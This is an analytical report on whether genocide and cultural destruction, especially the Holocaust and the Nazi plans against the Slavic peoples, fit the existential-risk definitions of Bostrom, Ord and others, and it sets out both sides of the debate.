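# Whether Genocide and the Destruction of Cultures Count as Existential Catastrophes

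## What "existential" means in the study of risk

In a small academic field about two decades old, "existential risk" means the danger that humanity will die out or permanently ruin its future. By the definition most researchers in the field use, no existential catastrophe has ever happened. Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews and wiped out whole communities across Europe, but the Holocaust does not meet that definition because humanity survived and, as far as anyone can tell, most of its possible futures stayed open. The question for this report is whether the murder of a people is an existential catastrophe or a terrible event of another kind.

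The dispute is usually about what "existential" should mean, and whether a definition that excludes genocide is unjust to the dead, rather than about how bad genocide is. An existential catastrophe is an event, and an existential risk is the chance that one will happen. The research group Convergence Analysis complains in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* that writers often use "existential risk" for both. For past events, the question has to be whether they were existential catastrophes.

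### Bostrom's grid

The usage goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by scope, meaning how large a group they would hit, and by intensity, meaning how badly they would hit each member of it. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, date its beginning as a unified discipline to that paper. Crossing three scopes with two intensities gives six cells, and Bostrom put an example in five of them:

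| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | theft of your car | death, for instance in a car crash |
| Local | recession in one country | genocide |
| Global | thinning of the ozone layer | X (existential risk) |

(Probability is a third dimension, which one can lay over the other two.)

In the personal row, the owner of a stolen car recovers from the loss. Death is terminal, but a terminal outcome need not kill anyone, since permanent severe brain damage and a lifetime in prison also count. In the local row, a country recovers from a recession, but the annihilation of a people is terminal. Bostrom notes that this "happened to several Indian nations". Permanent enslavement goes in the same cell. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan might also belong there because of its effect on the cities attacked, though in his view it would not permanently thwart humankind as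 a whole.

Bostrom's category of global, endurable risks includes thinning of the ozone layer, threats to biodiversity, moderate global warming, severe worldwide recessions and even a worldwide "dark age", provided that it passes. It also includes a world war fought with conventional weapons and "a Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade", because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom adds that "endurable" does not mean acceptable or not very serious.

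"Terminal" means the same in all three rows. A risk is terminal if it would annihilate its targets or leave them "irreversibly crippled in ways that radically reduce their potential" to live as they would wish. Genocide and human extinction are therefore in the same column, and genocide falls outside the cell marked X only because of its scope. A reader could fairly say that genocide is to a people roughly what an existential catastrophe is to humankind.

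One event can also fall into two cells. Bostrom says that the ten-year Reich in his example would be endurable for humanity but could be a local terminal risk for persecuted ethnic groups. Whether an event is terminal therefore depends on which group is being considered.

Bostrom later extended the scope axis. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, discusses a version of the grid from the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, in which an existential risk is "transgenerational" (affecting everyone alive and every generation that could come to exist) as well as terminal. The change makes explicit that much of what is at stake lies in the future. But it only partly separates extinction from genocide, since genocide also prevents later generations of the group it destroys.

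### Three definitions, none of them limited to extinction

In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 he revised the definition to cover the premature extinction of such life or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "premature" excludes an end that comes only when the universe runs down. Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will end then at the latest, and that such an end would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions. The word "desirable" makes clear that the potential for dreadful futures is not worth protecting.

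In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) shortened the definition of an existential catastrophe to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This definition does not mention extinction separately because extinction is one way of losing all potential. Greaves treats it as essentially equivalent to Bostrom's revision.

All three wordings cover some outcomes in which people survive. Ord sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of world that follows: one without humans, one without civilisation and no way to rebuild it, or one in which civilisation survives in a terrible and inescapable form. Bostrom's 2002 scheme has four classes. A "bang" is a sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life continues but never reaches "posthumanity", his term for a later stage in which technology has transformed human capacities. A "shriek" is a posthuman future that realises only a narrow band of what was possible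 and desirable. In a "whimper", the things we value gradually and irrevocably disappear, either completely or almost completely.

Under these definitions an existential catastrophe need not kill anybody, a point that critics of the field could make more of. Ord's example, which Convergence Analysis quotes, is an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress. If humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state, that decision would count even if everyone alive stayed healthy and content. Ord compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child, who does not suffer at once but loses much of their future. The standard usage therefore includes stagnation in which nobody dies but excludes the murder of a people. Its defenders can explain this by pointing to permanence and scale, but it does mean that the number of deaths doesn't determine whether a catastrophe is existential.

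The United States Congress defined "existential risk" more narrowly, as the potential for human extinction, in a law of December 2022 that is now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. This extinction-only definition is the easiest to apply, but it excludes a permanent worldwide tyranny, which Bostrom and Ord count as existential.

### Global catastrophic risk

Researchers also use a wider term, "global catastrophic risk", which loosely means a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, whether or not humanity could recover. Existential risks are a subset of these.

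The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, explained on its page for the 2008 book how large a disaster must be to count as a global catastrophe. One that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, would not qualify. One that killed 10 million people or did $10 trillion of damage, such as an influenza pandemic, would qualify even if some region of the world escaped unharmed. The editors deliberately left the definition vague between those two points. The number of Jews whom the Nazis murdered falls in that range, near the upper end, and the Second World War killed several times the upper figure.

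Other bodies use no number. In the same 2022 law, Congress described global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "global risk" for an event that would "negatively impact a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources". Both definitions leave open what counts as significant. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish non-profit organisation, does not include genocide among the five risks its yearly report now covers. Orback (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026*, introduces these as climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, artificial intelligence in military decision-making, and near-Earth asteroids.

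The wider term, global catastrophic risk, may cover the very largest genocides, but it generally fits genocide badly. It is defined by size, and adding up deaths tends to miss the different sort of loss involved in the destruction of a people. A small people can be wiped out completely with a few thousand deaths, far below any of these thresholds, while a pandemic can pass the upper threshold without destroying any people.

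### Four questions on which definitions differ

Much of the argument goes wrong because people use the word "existential" while answering different questions. There are at least four such questions: whose existence is at stake, what the catastrophe takes away, whether the loss must be permanent, and whether one can recognise a catastrophe by description alone or must make a value judgement.

Definitions of existential risk differ on whose existence is at stake. Bostrom's subject is Earth-originating intelligent life, and Ord uses "humanity" as shorthand for something similar. Neither means *Homo sapiens* as a biological species, so neither would call it a catastrophe if our descendants slowly evolved into another species and flourished. Ord also denies that "humanity" leaves out the value of animals, the environment or whoever succeeds us, in a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are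 existential risks just about humanity*. The standard definitions therefore already extend the subject beyond our species to whatever carries a valuable future. An inclusive definition also extends it to peoples, cultures or large parts of a population, and a people can cease to exist while the species grows.

Beard and Torres observe that earlier writers worried mainly about the process of dying out and the loss of life in it. Bostrom shifted attention to lost potential, meaning the good futures that a disaster would close off. However, Convergence Analysis finds no explicit account of "potential" in Bostrom, and Ord deliberately declined to define exactly how the set of possible futures determines it. Ord also leaves the threshold vague, but he says a catastrophe is existential only if "the greater part of our potential is gone" and hardly any of it is left.

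If a people and its language disappear for ever, humanity's future is permanently poorer, but most of its possible futures remain. Convergence Analysis classes such permanent but partial losses as "non-existential trajectory changes", and adds that "non-existential" does not mean unimportant. On the standard view, the lasting effects of most genocides would seem to belong in this category.

Permanence separates Bostrom's ten-year Reich from one that never ends. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, counts a collapse of civilisation as existential only if it is both global and irreversible, and classes a reversible global collapse as a global catastrophe. "Irreversible" is not always meant strictly, as Ord includes cases in which a remote chance of recovery remains. Requiring permanence does not by itself exclude genocide, because the loss is permanent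 when the killers succeed completely. Anyone who wants to exclude genocide has to rely on its scope or on the share of humanity's potential that it destroys. Where some of the people survive and rebuild, permanence is hard to judge because it is unclear what would count as the same people coming back.

The last of the four questions is whether applying the definition requires a value judgment. Anyone can apply Congress's definition by checking whether any humans are left, but applying Bostrom's or Ord's requires some view of which futures are good. For example, Ord mentions a world locked into a single fundamentalist religion as a dystopia that people might want, and its believers would presumably consider it a good future.

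Beard and Torres trace Bostrom's own view of the good to total utilitarianism, on which more happy people make for a better world, and transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to move beyond their biological limits. Someone who accepts neither might see nothing catastrophic in a "crunch", in which ordinary human life continues for millions of years.

Value judgements can also work in the other direction. Someone might think that much of the value of humanity's future lies in its variety of languages and ways of living. That person could accept Ord's wording and still hold that losing enough cultures would destroy most of humanity's potential. This would take a great many losses, so the argument would not make one genocide alone an existential catastrophe. But it shows that people who accept the same definition can disagree about which events meet it.

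### Why set the category apart?

Many authors give longtermism as the reason. This is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority of our time, and Beard and Torres connect its rise within the field to the growth of effective altruism after 2009. Ord puts humanity's age at about 200,000 years and says that the Earth will remain habitable for hundreds of millions more, enough for millions of generations. If people who do not yet exist matter as much as people alive today, then the harm of a disaster from which humanity recovers, however terrible, is limited to its own time and the years of rebuilding, while a disaster from which humanity never recovers also prevents nearly everything that would have come afterwards. Seen this way, even the worst events in history can look small beside the loss of the whole future, and Bostrom called past disasters "mere ripples" in such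 a comparison.

The reasoning assumes that it is bad if happy people never come to exist, a premise many people reject. Beard and Torres quote the philosopher Jan Narveson, who wanted existing people's lives to go well but was "neutral about making happy people". Someone who agrees with Narveson would still consider extinction a horror for those who die in it, but would not count the trillions of people never born as a loss.

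There is also a more practical reason, which does not depend on longtermism. Societies have mostly learned to handle disasters by suffering them and doing better afterward. Bostrom argues that this trial and error cannot work for existential catastrophes, because there is no second attempt, so people have to act before they have any experience to go on. Genocide is different at least for humanity as a whole, since the survivors and the victorious states could hold trials and write a convention after 1945, but a people that has been annihilated has no second attempt either.

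### The restrictive and the inclusive position

The strongest argument for the restrictive position is that some events would permanently close off everyone's future, and humanity needs a word for them because they call for a kind of foresight that no other disaster requires. Ord says the set of existential risks is diverse but "also exclusive", and he leaves out even new dark ages, "terrible though they would be". If the word covered both the Holocaust and the end of all human life, it would no longer mark the difference between them, and researchers would soon have to invent another that did. On this view, calling an event "not existential" means that humanity could go on after it, and implies nothing about how evil the event was or how much its victims matter.

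The inclusive position starts from the victims. People belong to particular peoples, with their own languages, ancestors, and hopes for descendants. When someone destroys all of that, the victims have no wider future in which the loss is made good, so for them the end is as total as extinction. Counting only the end of humanity as existential is therefore a moral choice, made from a standpoint the victims never occupied. The choice also does harm, because "existential" is the gravest term for a risk. When the term is reserved for things that have not happened and denied to exterminations that have, people learn to see the destruction of actual peoples as something from which "we" recovered.

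Ordinary usage partly supports the inclusive side. In everyday speech and in politics, an existential threat is a threat to the existence of something the speaker names or takes for granted, such as a state, a people, a company or a trade. When an Israeli prime minister calls an Iranian bomb an existential threat, he means a threat to Israel, not to the human species. Researchers in Bostrom's tradition don't say what is threatened because they have already defined it as humanity. A listener who doesn't know this will hear "the Holocaust was not an existential catastrophe" as a claim about the Jews of Europe, which would be false.

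## The Holocaust

There were around 16.5 million Jews in the world in 1939, about 9.5 million of them in Europe. Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered roughly six million, close to two-thirds of Europe's Jews and more than a third of all Jews. By 1945 some 11 million were left. The world's Jewish population is now a little under 16 million, still slightly below its pre-war size, while the human population has grown from a little over two billion to more than eight billion. The demographer Sergio DellaPergola has estimated that without the Holocaust there might now be between 26 and 32 million Jews.

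Poland had the largest Jewish community in Europe, about 3.3 million people, and the Germans killed around nine in ten of them. Estimates of Poland's Jewish population today range from under five thousand to about twenty thousand.

The linguist Solomon Birnbaum estimated that about five million of the six million Jews killed in the Holocaust spoke Yiddish. There had been perhaps 11 million speakers before the war. Eastern Europe had Yiddish newspapers, schools, theatres, trade unions and political parties, and Vilna had a research institute, YIVO, which moved its headquarters to New York in 1940. Nearly all of this ended within a few years. Yiddish also declined for reasons other than the Holocaust. Stalin's government closed Yiddish institutions and in 1952 shot several leading writers, American Jews mostly raised their children in English, and Israel promoted Hebrew. Yiddish still has roughly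 half a million to a million speakers, most of them in Hasidic communities in New York, Israel and a few other places, but the secular Yiddish-speaking world of Warsaw and Vilna in 1939 no longer exists.

The Jews survived as a people, and in 1948 some of them founded a state, but the society that most of the victims belonged to did not survive. Whether "the group" recovered therefore depends on whether the term refers to the Jewish people or to that society.

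### Lemkin and Arendt on what genocide destroys

Raphael Lemkin, a Polish-Jewish lawyer who escaped to the United States in 1941, coined the word "genocide" in his 1944 book *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe*. *International Law and Human Plurality in the Shadow of Totalitarianism* (Benhabib, 2009) recounts that in 1933 he had already sent a League of Nations conference a proposal for two new international crimes, "barbarity" and "vandalism". Roughly, barbarity covered attacks on the members of a group, and vandalism covered the destruction of its cultural works.

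By genocide Lemkin meant more than mass killing. He described a coordinated plan to destroy the foundations of a national group's life, including its political institutions, language, religion and economy as well as the lives of its members, with the aim of destroying the group itself. (The United Nations convention of 1948 left out most of the cultural part, which matters more for peoples such as the Crow.)

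Lemkin argued in 1944 that the destruction of a nation is also a loss to people outside it, because the world has only as much culture as its national groups create and loses everything the destroyed nation would have contributed later. Benhabib traces this view to the eighteenth-century philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder, who held that no art or culture is possible without a group to produce it. Lemkin made this argument about lost potential almost sixty years before Bostrom's paper.

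Hannah Arendt, a German-Jewish political theorist who was also a refugee, held a related view. In a 1946 letter to the philosopher Karl Jaspers, quoted in Public Seminar's *Thought Defying Evil* (2013), she wondered whether "an organized attempt" to "eradicate the concept of a human being" lay behind the death camps. In her 1963 book on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised deportations to the camps, she argued that expelling people is an offence against other nations, while genocide is "an attack upon human diversity as such". She thought diversity was part of being human, and that the word "mankind" would mean nothing without it. The verdict she wrote for Eichmann condemned him for a policy of "not wanting to share the earth" with the Jews and several other nations.

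Lemkin valued peoples as makers of culture. Arendt, on Benhabib's reading, was sceptical of groups that people belong to by birth, and valued plurality, the fact that each of us sees a shared world from a different place. They also disagreed about whether genocide was new. In unpublished notes, Lemkin traced it back to the Aztecs, the Incas and the early Christians, and he thought the Holocaust stood out for its intensity and extent rather than its logic. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, Arendt called genocide a crime "unknown before". If Lemkin was right, an inclusive definition will cover many events besides the Holocaust, including much earlier ones.

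Both writers explain why it is incomplete to describe the Holocaust as six million separate murders, but neither argues that it destroyed most of humanity's future.

### The "mere ripples" passage

Much of the debate about the Holocaust and existential risk concerns a few lines of Bostrom's 2002 paper, where he argues that trial and error cannot prepare people for existential risks. Bostrom lists the dangers that have shaped our habits, from dangerous animals, hostile tribes and poisonous foods to Chernobyl, Bhopal, earthquakes, the two World Wars, smallpox, the Black Death and AIDS. He grants that such events are tragic "to the people immediately affected", but writes that from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

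Bostrom's list of disasters that he calls ripples includes World War II but does not name the Holocaust separately, though most readers will take the war to include it. In the next sentence, he explains that he calls these disasters ripples because they have not "significantly affected" how much people suffer or enjoy life overall, and have not "determined the long-term fate of our species".

Bostrom's claim about suffering is either nearly trivial or doubtful, depending on what he means. Demographers estimate that more than 100 billion people have ever lived, and the Second World War killed perhaps 70 million, less than a tenth of one per cent. If he means that the war added only a small fraction to all the suffering in history, he is probably right, but the same is true of almost any event. If he means that the suffering it added was not significant in itself, few people would agree. Smallpox,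 which killed something like 300 million people in the twentieth century alone, is a poor example on either reading. The restrictive definition doesn't need this claim, because an event could double all the suffering in history and still leave humanity's future open.

The definition does need something like the claim about humanity's long-term fate, but Bostrom's own paper gives reason to doubt that claim. About a page later, he names the first test of an atomic bomb as the first existential risk that humans created, and says that the nuclear arsenals built afterwards posed a much greater one. The Allies built that bomb during the Second World War, at first largely because they feared Germany would get one. If a nuclear war ever ends civilisation, it will have been wrong to say that the Second World War did nothing to determine our fate. It would have been safer to say that the war has not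 done so as far as anyone can yet tell. It is harder, though, to trace any comparable effect on the species to the Holocaust itself.

The phrase "the people immediately affected" is also a problem when the disaster is a genocide. It suggests that the harm is confined to those who were there, and that it looks small from a wider human viewpoint. Arendt thought that genocide in particular was a crime against the human status that everybody shares. She was writing about what kind of wrong genocide is, and Bostrom about how much difference it made afterwards, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But a reader of Arendt will find it strange that Bostrom invokes "humankind as a whole" to make the event look smaller.

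### Trivialising the past and licensing the future

Torres has raised two objections that are easily confused. One is that comparing atrocities with existential catastrophes trivialises the dead. In Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, Torres takes the World Wars on Bostrom's list to include the Holocaust, and points out that on Bostrom's larger estimates of the future population, it would take trillions of such wars to approach the loss from one existential catastrophe, which makes any actual atrocity seem almost negligible by comparison.

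The other objection is about how people might use the comparison. Torres fears that longtermists give themselves a "moral excuse" to play down comparable atrocities in future, or even to commit one. In a short book announced on the EA Forum as *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?*, Torres contends that longtermism has "all the ideological ingredients needed to justify a genocidal catastrophe". The reasoning is that if the whole future is at stake, killing a very large number of people to slightly reduce the risk to it could count as the right choice.

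This is the more serious of the two charges, but it isn't really about the definition. Someone who would sacrifice a people for the sake of the far future relies on a way of adding up lives, and could keep using it after agreeing to call the Holocaust an existential catastrophe. A moral limit on what one may do to people would stop them.

Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods (2021), who work in the environmental humanities, complain in *Calamity Theory* that nobody in the field of existential risk discusses what "existential" means, and that researchers use it simply for the whole of human existence in crisis. In the philosophical tradition from Kierkegaard to Simone de Beauvoir and Frantz Fanon, "existence" is first of all the existence of a particular person, who is embodied, mortal, dependent on other people, and in danger from particular circumstances. Schuster and Woods conclude that reducing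 existential risk makes sense only in concrete situations of suffering, such as colonialism and racism. They also take up the theorist Claire Colebrook's charge that Bostrom wants to preserve intelligence rather than people, so that only the loss of intelligent life counts as extinction and anything less is "merely" genocide.

This is not a very strong point about vocabulary. Bostrom defines "existential risk" precisely, and a technical term does not have to match how every school of philosophy uses the same adjective. But the inclusive side needs a reason to ask *whose* existence is in question before anyone starts to measure, and the existential tradition supplies one.

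In *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, an episode of the feminism and technology podcast The Good Robot, Schuster and Woods also said that the field treats past genocides as blips on the way to a higher intelligence. They found it oddly ahistorical to use a purely imagined extinction to reduce the significance of the colonial genocides and the wars of the twentieth century. In *Anti-Apocalyptic Methods for Apocalypse Studies*, an essay for CAPAS, the University of Heidelberg's centre for apocalyptic studies, Schuster calls the result "unnecessarily callous" towards historical mass violence, which Bostrom classes as catastrophe rather than existential risk. Schuster and Woods would rather expand the meaning of "existential", and they think that consent, consultation and cooperation do much to make the world less risky.

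"Blips" is their word, not Bostrom's. Schuster's summary also omits that Bostrom put genocide in the terminal column of his grid. The charge of callousness still seems fair for the phrase "mere ripples". Bostrom could have made his point about preparedness without the metaphor.

### Replies to the critics

*Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, an essay on the EA Forum, answers Torres with the analogy that calling one horrible event a genocide and another a murder does not mean condoning murder. The essay makes this point about climate change, but it also applies to the Holocaust. Lemkin's career supports it, since he thought the law needed a separate word for the destruction of a group but never suggested that ordinary murder therefore mattered less.

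The essay also gives the context of another line that Torres quotes. Bostrom once called a collapse of global civilisation from which humanity recovers "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". In his next sentence he added that in our moral attitudes "perhaps we should simply view both as unimaginably bad outcomes", meaning both the collapse and an existential catastrophe. This is strong evidence against the charge that he thinks only existential catastrophes matter. It does little to defend the passage about ripples, which is not followed by a similar qualification.

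In the discussion of *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?*, a forum user called AlexHT put the general point more bluntly, saying that some things are bigger than others and the smaller ones can still be very bad. That is true, and hardly anyone denies it, but the critics doubt whether size is the right measure for the destruction of a people.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, concedes much more. Belfield (2021), in *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, grants that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true" but argues that later versions of the view, above all Ord's, avoid them. He takes Bostrom's commitments one at a time:

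- Total utilitarianism strongly supports longtermism, but longtermism does not require it. Ord also finds support in conservatism, in virtue ethics and in obligations to the past.
- Nobody has to count simulated people. If humanity merely stays on Earth for as long as a typical mammal species lasts, there are still trillions of future people to consider.
- Bostrom tied existential risk to a failure to reach technological maturity. Ord speaks only of humanity's potential, and proposes a "Long Reflection" in which people decide what to do with it. They might decide never to leave Earth or become posthuman, and longtermists would not have to regard that as a catastrophe.

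Belfield responds to the fear that longtermism could justify mass murder by saying that critics have long made the same objection to every form of consequentialism, and that longtermism need not be consequentialist.

Torres answers in the forum discussion that the target was always Bostrom's system of claims, and that today's longtermists have inherited a great deal from it. This is probably right as intellectual history, but people can adopt a concept without adopting the ethics of the person who introduced it.

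Belfield's argument is a good answer to the suspicion that the field belittles the dead for the sake of digital posthumans. It does not change the classification, because Ord's definition of existential catastrophe excludes the Holocaust, as Bostrom's does. But it may change the attitude that accompanies the classification. Someone who believes, as Ord does, that we have obligations to the past has a reason to mourn Yiddish Vilna that does not depend on total happiness, and can mourn it while agreeing that humanity's potential survived.

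### The argument from consistency

Bostrom's critics also have an argument that doesn't depend on his remark about ripples. It is based on his own grid, in which he applies the same test of a terminal outcome to a people as to humankind. If the permanent loss of a future is what makes human extinction so different from other disasters, it is hard to see why the same loss should have a different name when it happens to a people. On this argument, "existential" should cover the whole terminal column, and anyone who means only the cell for humankind can say "existential for humanity".

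Bostrom put the fatal car crash in the same column as genocide, which creates a difficulty. Death takes a person's entire future, so if consistency requires us to call genocide existential, it seems to require the same for every road death, and the word then becomes useless to both sides.

The inclusive side can reply that a people, unlike a person, has no natural lifespan. It continues through its children, language and institutions, and could in principle last as long as humanity does. Destroying it therefore takes away an open-ended future, as destroying the species would. IEET's *A New Typology of Risks* gives this some support. In it, Torres objects that the later version of the grid puts "transgenerational" at the top of a scale that otherwise measures how far a harm spreads in space, which wrongly implies that personal and local harms cannot pass down the generations. Torres's example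 is a survivable mutation that parents pass on indefinitely, but genocide is at least as good an example.

This answers the car crash objection but leaves open which groups count. Villages, dialects and religious orders also have open-ended futures, and they disappear all the time. The Genocide Convention protects national, ethnic, racial and religious groups, but not political ones. Lemkin would presumably have included the groups that carry a culture, while Arendt might have distrusted any such list.

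The inclusive side also cannot use "genocide" as the test, because genocide is defined by the intent to destroy a group in whole or in part. International courts found genocide at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys in 1995, but the Bosniaks survived as a people. A disease that killed every member of a small people would be terminal for them without being genocide. An inclusive definition built on Bostrom's test therefore has to refer to the destruction of a people, whatever the cause, and will leave out many genocides that did not destroy the whole group.

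Defenders of the restrictive definition reply that human extinction differs from the destruction of one people in more than size. When the Germans destroyed the Jews of Vilna, other people remained who could mourn them and rescue some of their books. After human extinction, nobody could do either. This is a real difference in kind, and it gives researchers good reason to want a separate term.

The claim that humanity kept its potential after 1945 assumes that other people and other cultures could go on to realise about as much value as before, which the two sides probably don't both accept. If value is measured by the total number of good lives, the assumption plainly holds, since the world has added some six billion people since then. For Lemkin it holds only partly, because nobody else will make what Yiddish-speaking Jews would have made. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how far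 one people's future can replace another's. Even on Lemkin's view, though, most of humanity's possible achievements remain possible after one such loss, so the Holocaust still doesn't count as an existential catastrophe under the restrictive definition.

The other restrictive reply is that the classification doesn't measure wrongness. An asteroid that wiped out humanity would be an existential catastrophe but nobody's crime, while the Holocaust was among the worst crimes in history but left humanity's future open. "Not existential" therefore cannot mean "less wicked". The logic seems unanswerable, but the reply assumes that "existential" is a neutral label, and people in the field do not treat it as one. Torres had mocked the word as scary-sounding, and *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* replies that extinction or permanent harm to humanity deserves a scary-sounding term. If people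 value the word partly because it is frightening, then those who object when it is withheld from the Holocaust have not misunderstood it.

### Existential for whom?

A middle position holds that the Holocaust was an existential catastrophe for the Jews of Europe but not for humanity. Bostrom comes close to this view in his remarks on the ten-year Reich. It treats "existential" as a relative term, like "fatal", so a sentence that uses the word has to name the group affected. This fits ordinary speech, and researchers can keep their distinction by adding "for humanity".

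Whether the Holocaust was an existential catastrophe depends on which group is meant. On any reading, it ended the Yiddish-speaking society of Eastern Europe. It very nearly ended the Jewish population of Europe as a whole. Many survivors emigrated, and the continent now has roughly 1.3 million Jews. The officials who met at Wannsee in January 1942 listed 11 million Jews to be killed, including those of Britain, Ireland, Sweden and Switzerland, which Germany did not control. Jews worldwide therefore faced something close to an existential risk, and Germany's defeat kept it from becoming an existential catastrophe.

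The relative definition does not fully answer the original complaint. Somebody who resents hearing that humanity recovered from the Holocaust may also resent hearing that the Jews did. In The Good Robot's interview with Schuster and Woods, one of the hosts asked why we should count genocides as existential and "not just kind of local risks". The relative definition still treats genocide as local, because it counts a genocide as existential only relative to the group that suffered it.

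Arendt would have had a deeper objection, because she thought the judges in Jerusalem should have treated Eichmann's crime as a crime against humanity, committed on the body of the Jewish people. Calling the Holocaust a catastrophe "for them, not for us" comes uncomfortably close to the thinking she wanted the court to reject. But a crime against humanity need not end humanity's future. If the Nazis denied that human beings must share the earth with people unlike themselves, they wronged everyone, including people in countries the war never reached. Unlike most others wronged in this way, the Jews of Vilna also lost their future.

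## The Nazi war on the Slavic peoples and the Reich that might have lasted

German planners meant to starve, expel or absorb most of the people of Poland, Belarus, western Ukraine and the Czech lands, and to settle Germans in their place. Germany lost the war before carrying out more than a small part of this plan, though that part killed millions. The Slavic peoples survived, so the case is largely about what might have happened to them, and to everyone else, if Germany had won.

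### The Hunger Plan

On 2 May 1941, seven weeks before Germany invaded the Soviet Union, senior officials from several Berlin ministries met to discuss the economics of the invasion. The Nuremberg Trials Project lists their one-page note as *Memorandum on the economic consequences of the invasion of the Soviet Union* (1941). They concluded that Germany could continue the war only if Russia fed all the German armed forces in the third year of the war, and that "many millions of people will be starved to death" if Germany took what it needed. They most wanted oil seeds and oil cake, followed by grain.

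The reasoning came mainly from Herbert Backe, the state secretary in the food ministry. Ukraine and southern Russia grew more grain than they ate, while the forest zone to the north, which included Moscow and Leningrad, lived off their surplus. Backe reckoned that the Soviet population had grown by some thirty million since the First World War, mostly in the cities, and was eating grain that Russia used to export. If the army cut the north off from the south, Germany could have the surplus. The economic staff for the occupation wrote in guidelines of 23 May 1941 that tens of millions of people would become superfluous and would die or have to move to Siberia. The SS general Erich von dem Bach-Zelewski testified at Nuremberg that Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had told senior officers before the invasion to expect thirty million deaths.

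Historians now call this the Hunger Plan. *The Meeting of the Staatssekretäre on 2 May 1941 and the Wehrmacht* describes wide differences among them over the army's role and over how much the plan shaped its orders. Alex J. Kay, a historian of the occupation, thinks the May meeting was as significant as the Wannsee conference, because state secretaries discussed the murder of millions at both. One page of notes is a thin basis for that comparison, but the guidelines of 23 May are much longer and just as blunt. They make it hard to argue that the officials had only been thinking aloud.

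The German army never had enough troops to seal off whole regions, and many people got out of the cities to look for food. It came closest to carrying out the plan where it held people behind wire or a siege line. Soviet prisoners of war were starved in open-air camps, and in besieged Leningrad around 800,000 to a million civilians died, mostly of hunger.

### Generalplan Ost

Generalplan Ost, the "General Plan for the East", was a series of schemes for settling the conquered land. Heinemann, Oberkrome and colleagues, in *Wissenschaft, Planung, Vertreibung*, count five versions between 1940 and 1943. (Their book is the catalogue of a 2006 exhibition by the German Research Foundation, which had paid for much of the planning.) Four versions came from Himmler's resettlement agency, where the agronomist Konrad Meyer ran the planning department, and one from the Reich Security Main Office, the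 SS body in charge of the police.

The plans grew with the army's conquests. In early 1940 Himmler's staff wanted to remove 3.4 million Polish citizens from the provinces that Germany had annexed, according to Christoph Kamissek's article on the history education site Lernen aus der Geschichte. By November 1941 the Security Main Office was also planning for the rest of Poland, the Baltic region, Belarus and western Ukraine. It wanted to deport 31 million of the 45 million inhabitants it counted there, keep the other 14 million as forced labour, and settle ten million Germans over thirty years. Yad Vashem, the Israeli Holocaust memorial, gives the same figures for deportees and settlers, and names western Siberia as the destination for the deportees.

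In April 1942, Erhard Wetzel, an official in the ministry for the occupied East, criticised these numbers as too low (Heinemann 2016). He believed that 60 to 65 million people lived in the area and that 46 to 51 million of them would have to be removed. He assumed that the five or six million Jews among the inhabitants would not need to be transported because the Germans would already have killed them.

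Most of the percentages that people quote also come from Wetzel's criticism. According to Military Wiki, an online encyclopedia written by volunteers, the planners wanted to remove 80 to 85 per cent of Poles, 75 per cent of Belarusians, 65 per cent of Ukrainians and half of the Czechs, and to turn the remaining Belarusians, Ukrainians and Czechs into Germans. Wetzel calculated that this meant deporting between 16 and 20.4 million Poles, depending on whether the starting population was 20 or 24 million.

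According to the same list, the Germans would have killed 50 to 60 per cent of Russians and sent another 15 per cent to Siberia. These figures are much less reliable. The regions in the Security Main Office's plan, as Heinemann lists them, do not include Russia proper, so it is hard to see where a percentage for all Russians could have come from. Some Germans certainly discussed the idea, though. The anthropologist Wolfgang Abel, who had examined Russian prisoners of war, contemplated liquidating the Russian people, and Wetzel replied that this was hardly feasible and was out of the question for political and economic reasons.

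Meyer's own plan of June 1942 reads far more mildly. He wanted 4.8 million settlers in 25 years, living in three large "settlement marches" and around 36 fortified strongpoints, and he proposed to move the inhabitants onto collective-farm land instead of deporting them. But Heinemann points out that the intended population in his tables is millions smaller than the existing one. Meyer wanted three million fewer inhabitants in the Leningrad region alone, and he did not explain what would happen to the people his figures left out.

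The Czechs were in a different position, because the Germans needed their factories. One wartime memorandum, printed in the Enzyklopädie des europäischen Ostens, called it impossible to expel all 7.2 million of them, because there was nowhere to put them, there were no Germans to replace them, and the Reich could not do without their labour. It recommended Germanisation instead. In October 1941 Reinhard Heydrich, who had just taken over the government in Prague, set out his programme in a speech to German officials. Infosperber (2020), which published the text, concludes that Heydrich had only postponed the destruction of the Czech people until final victory, and was already preparing it while Czech workers made weapons for the war.

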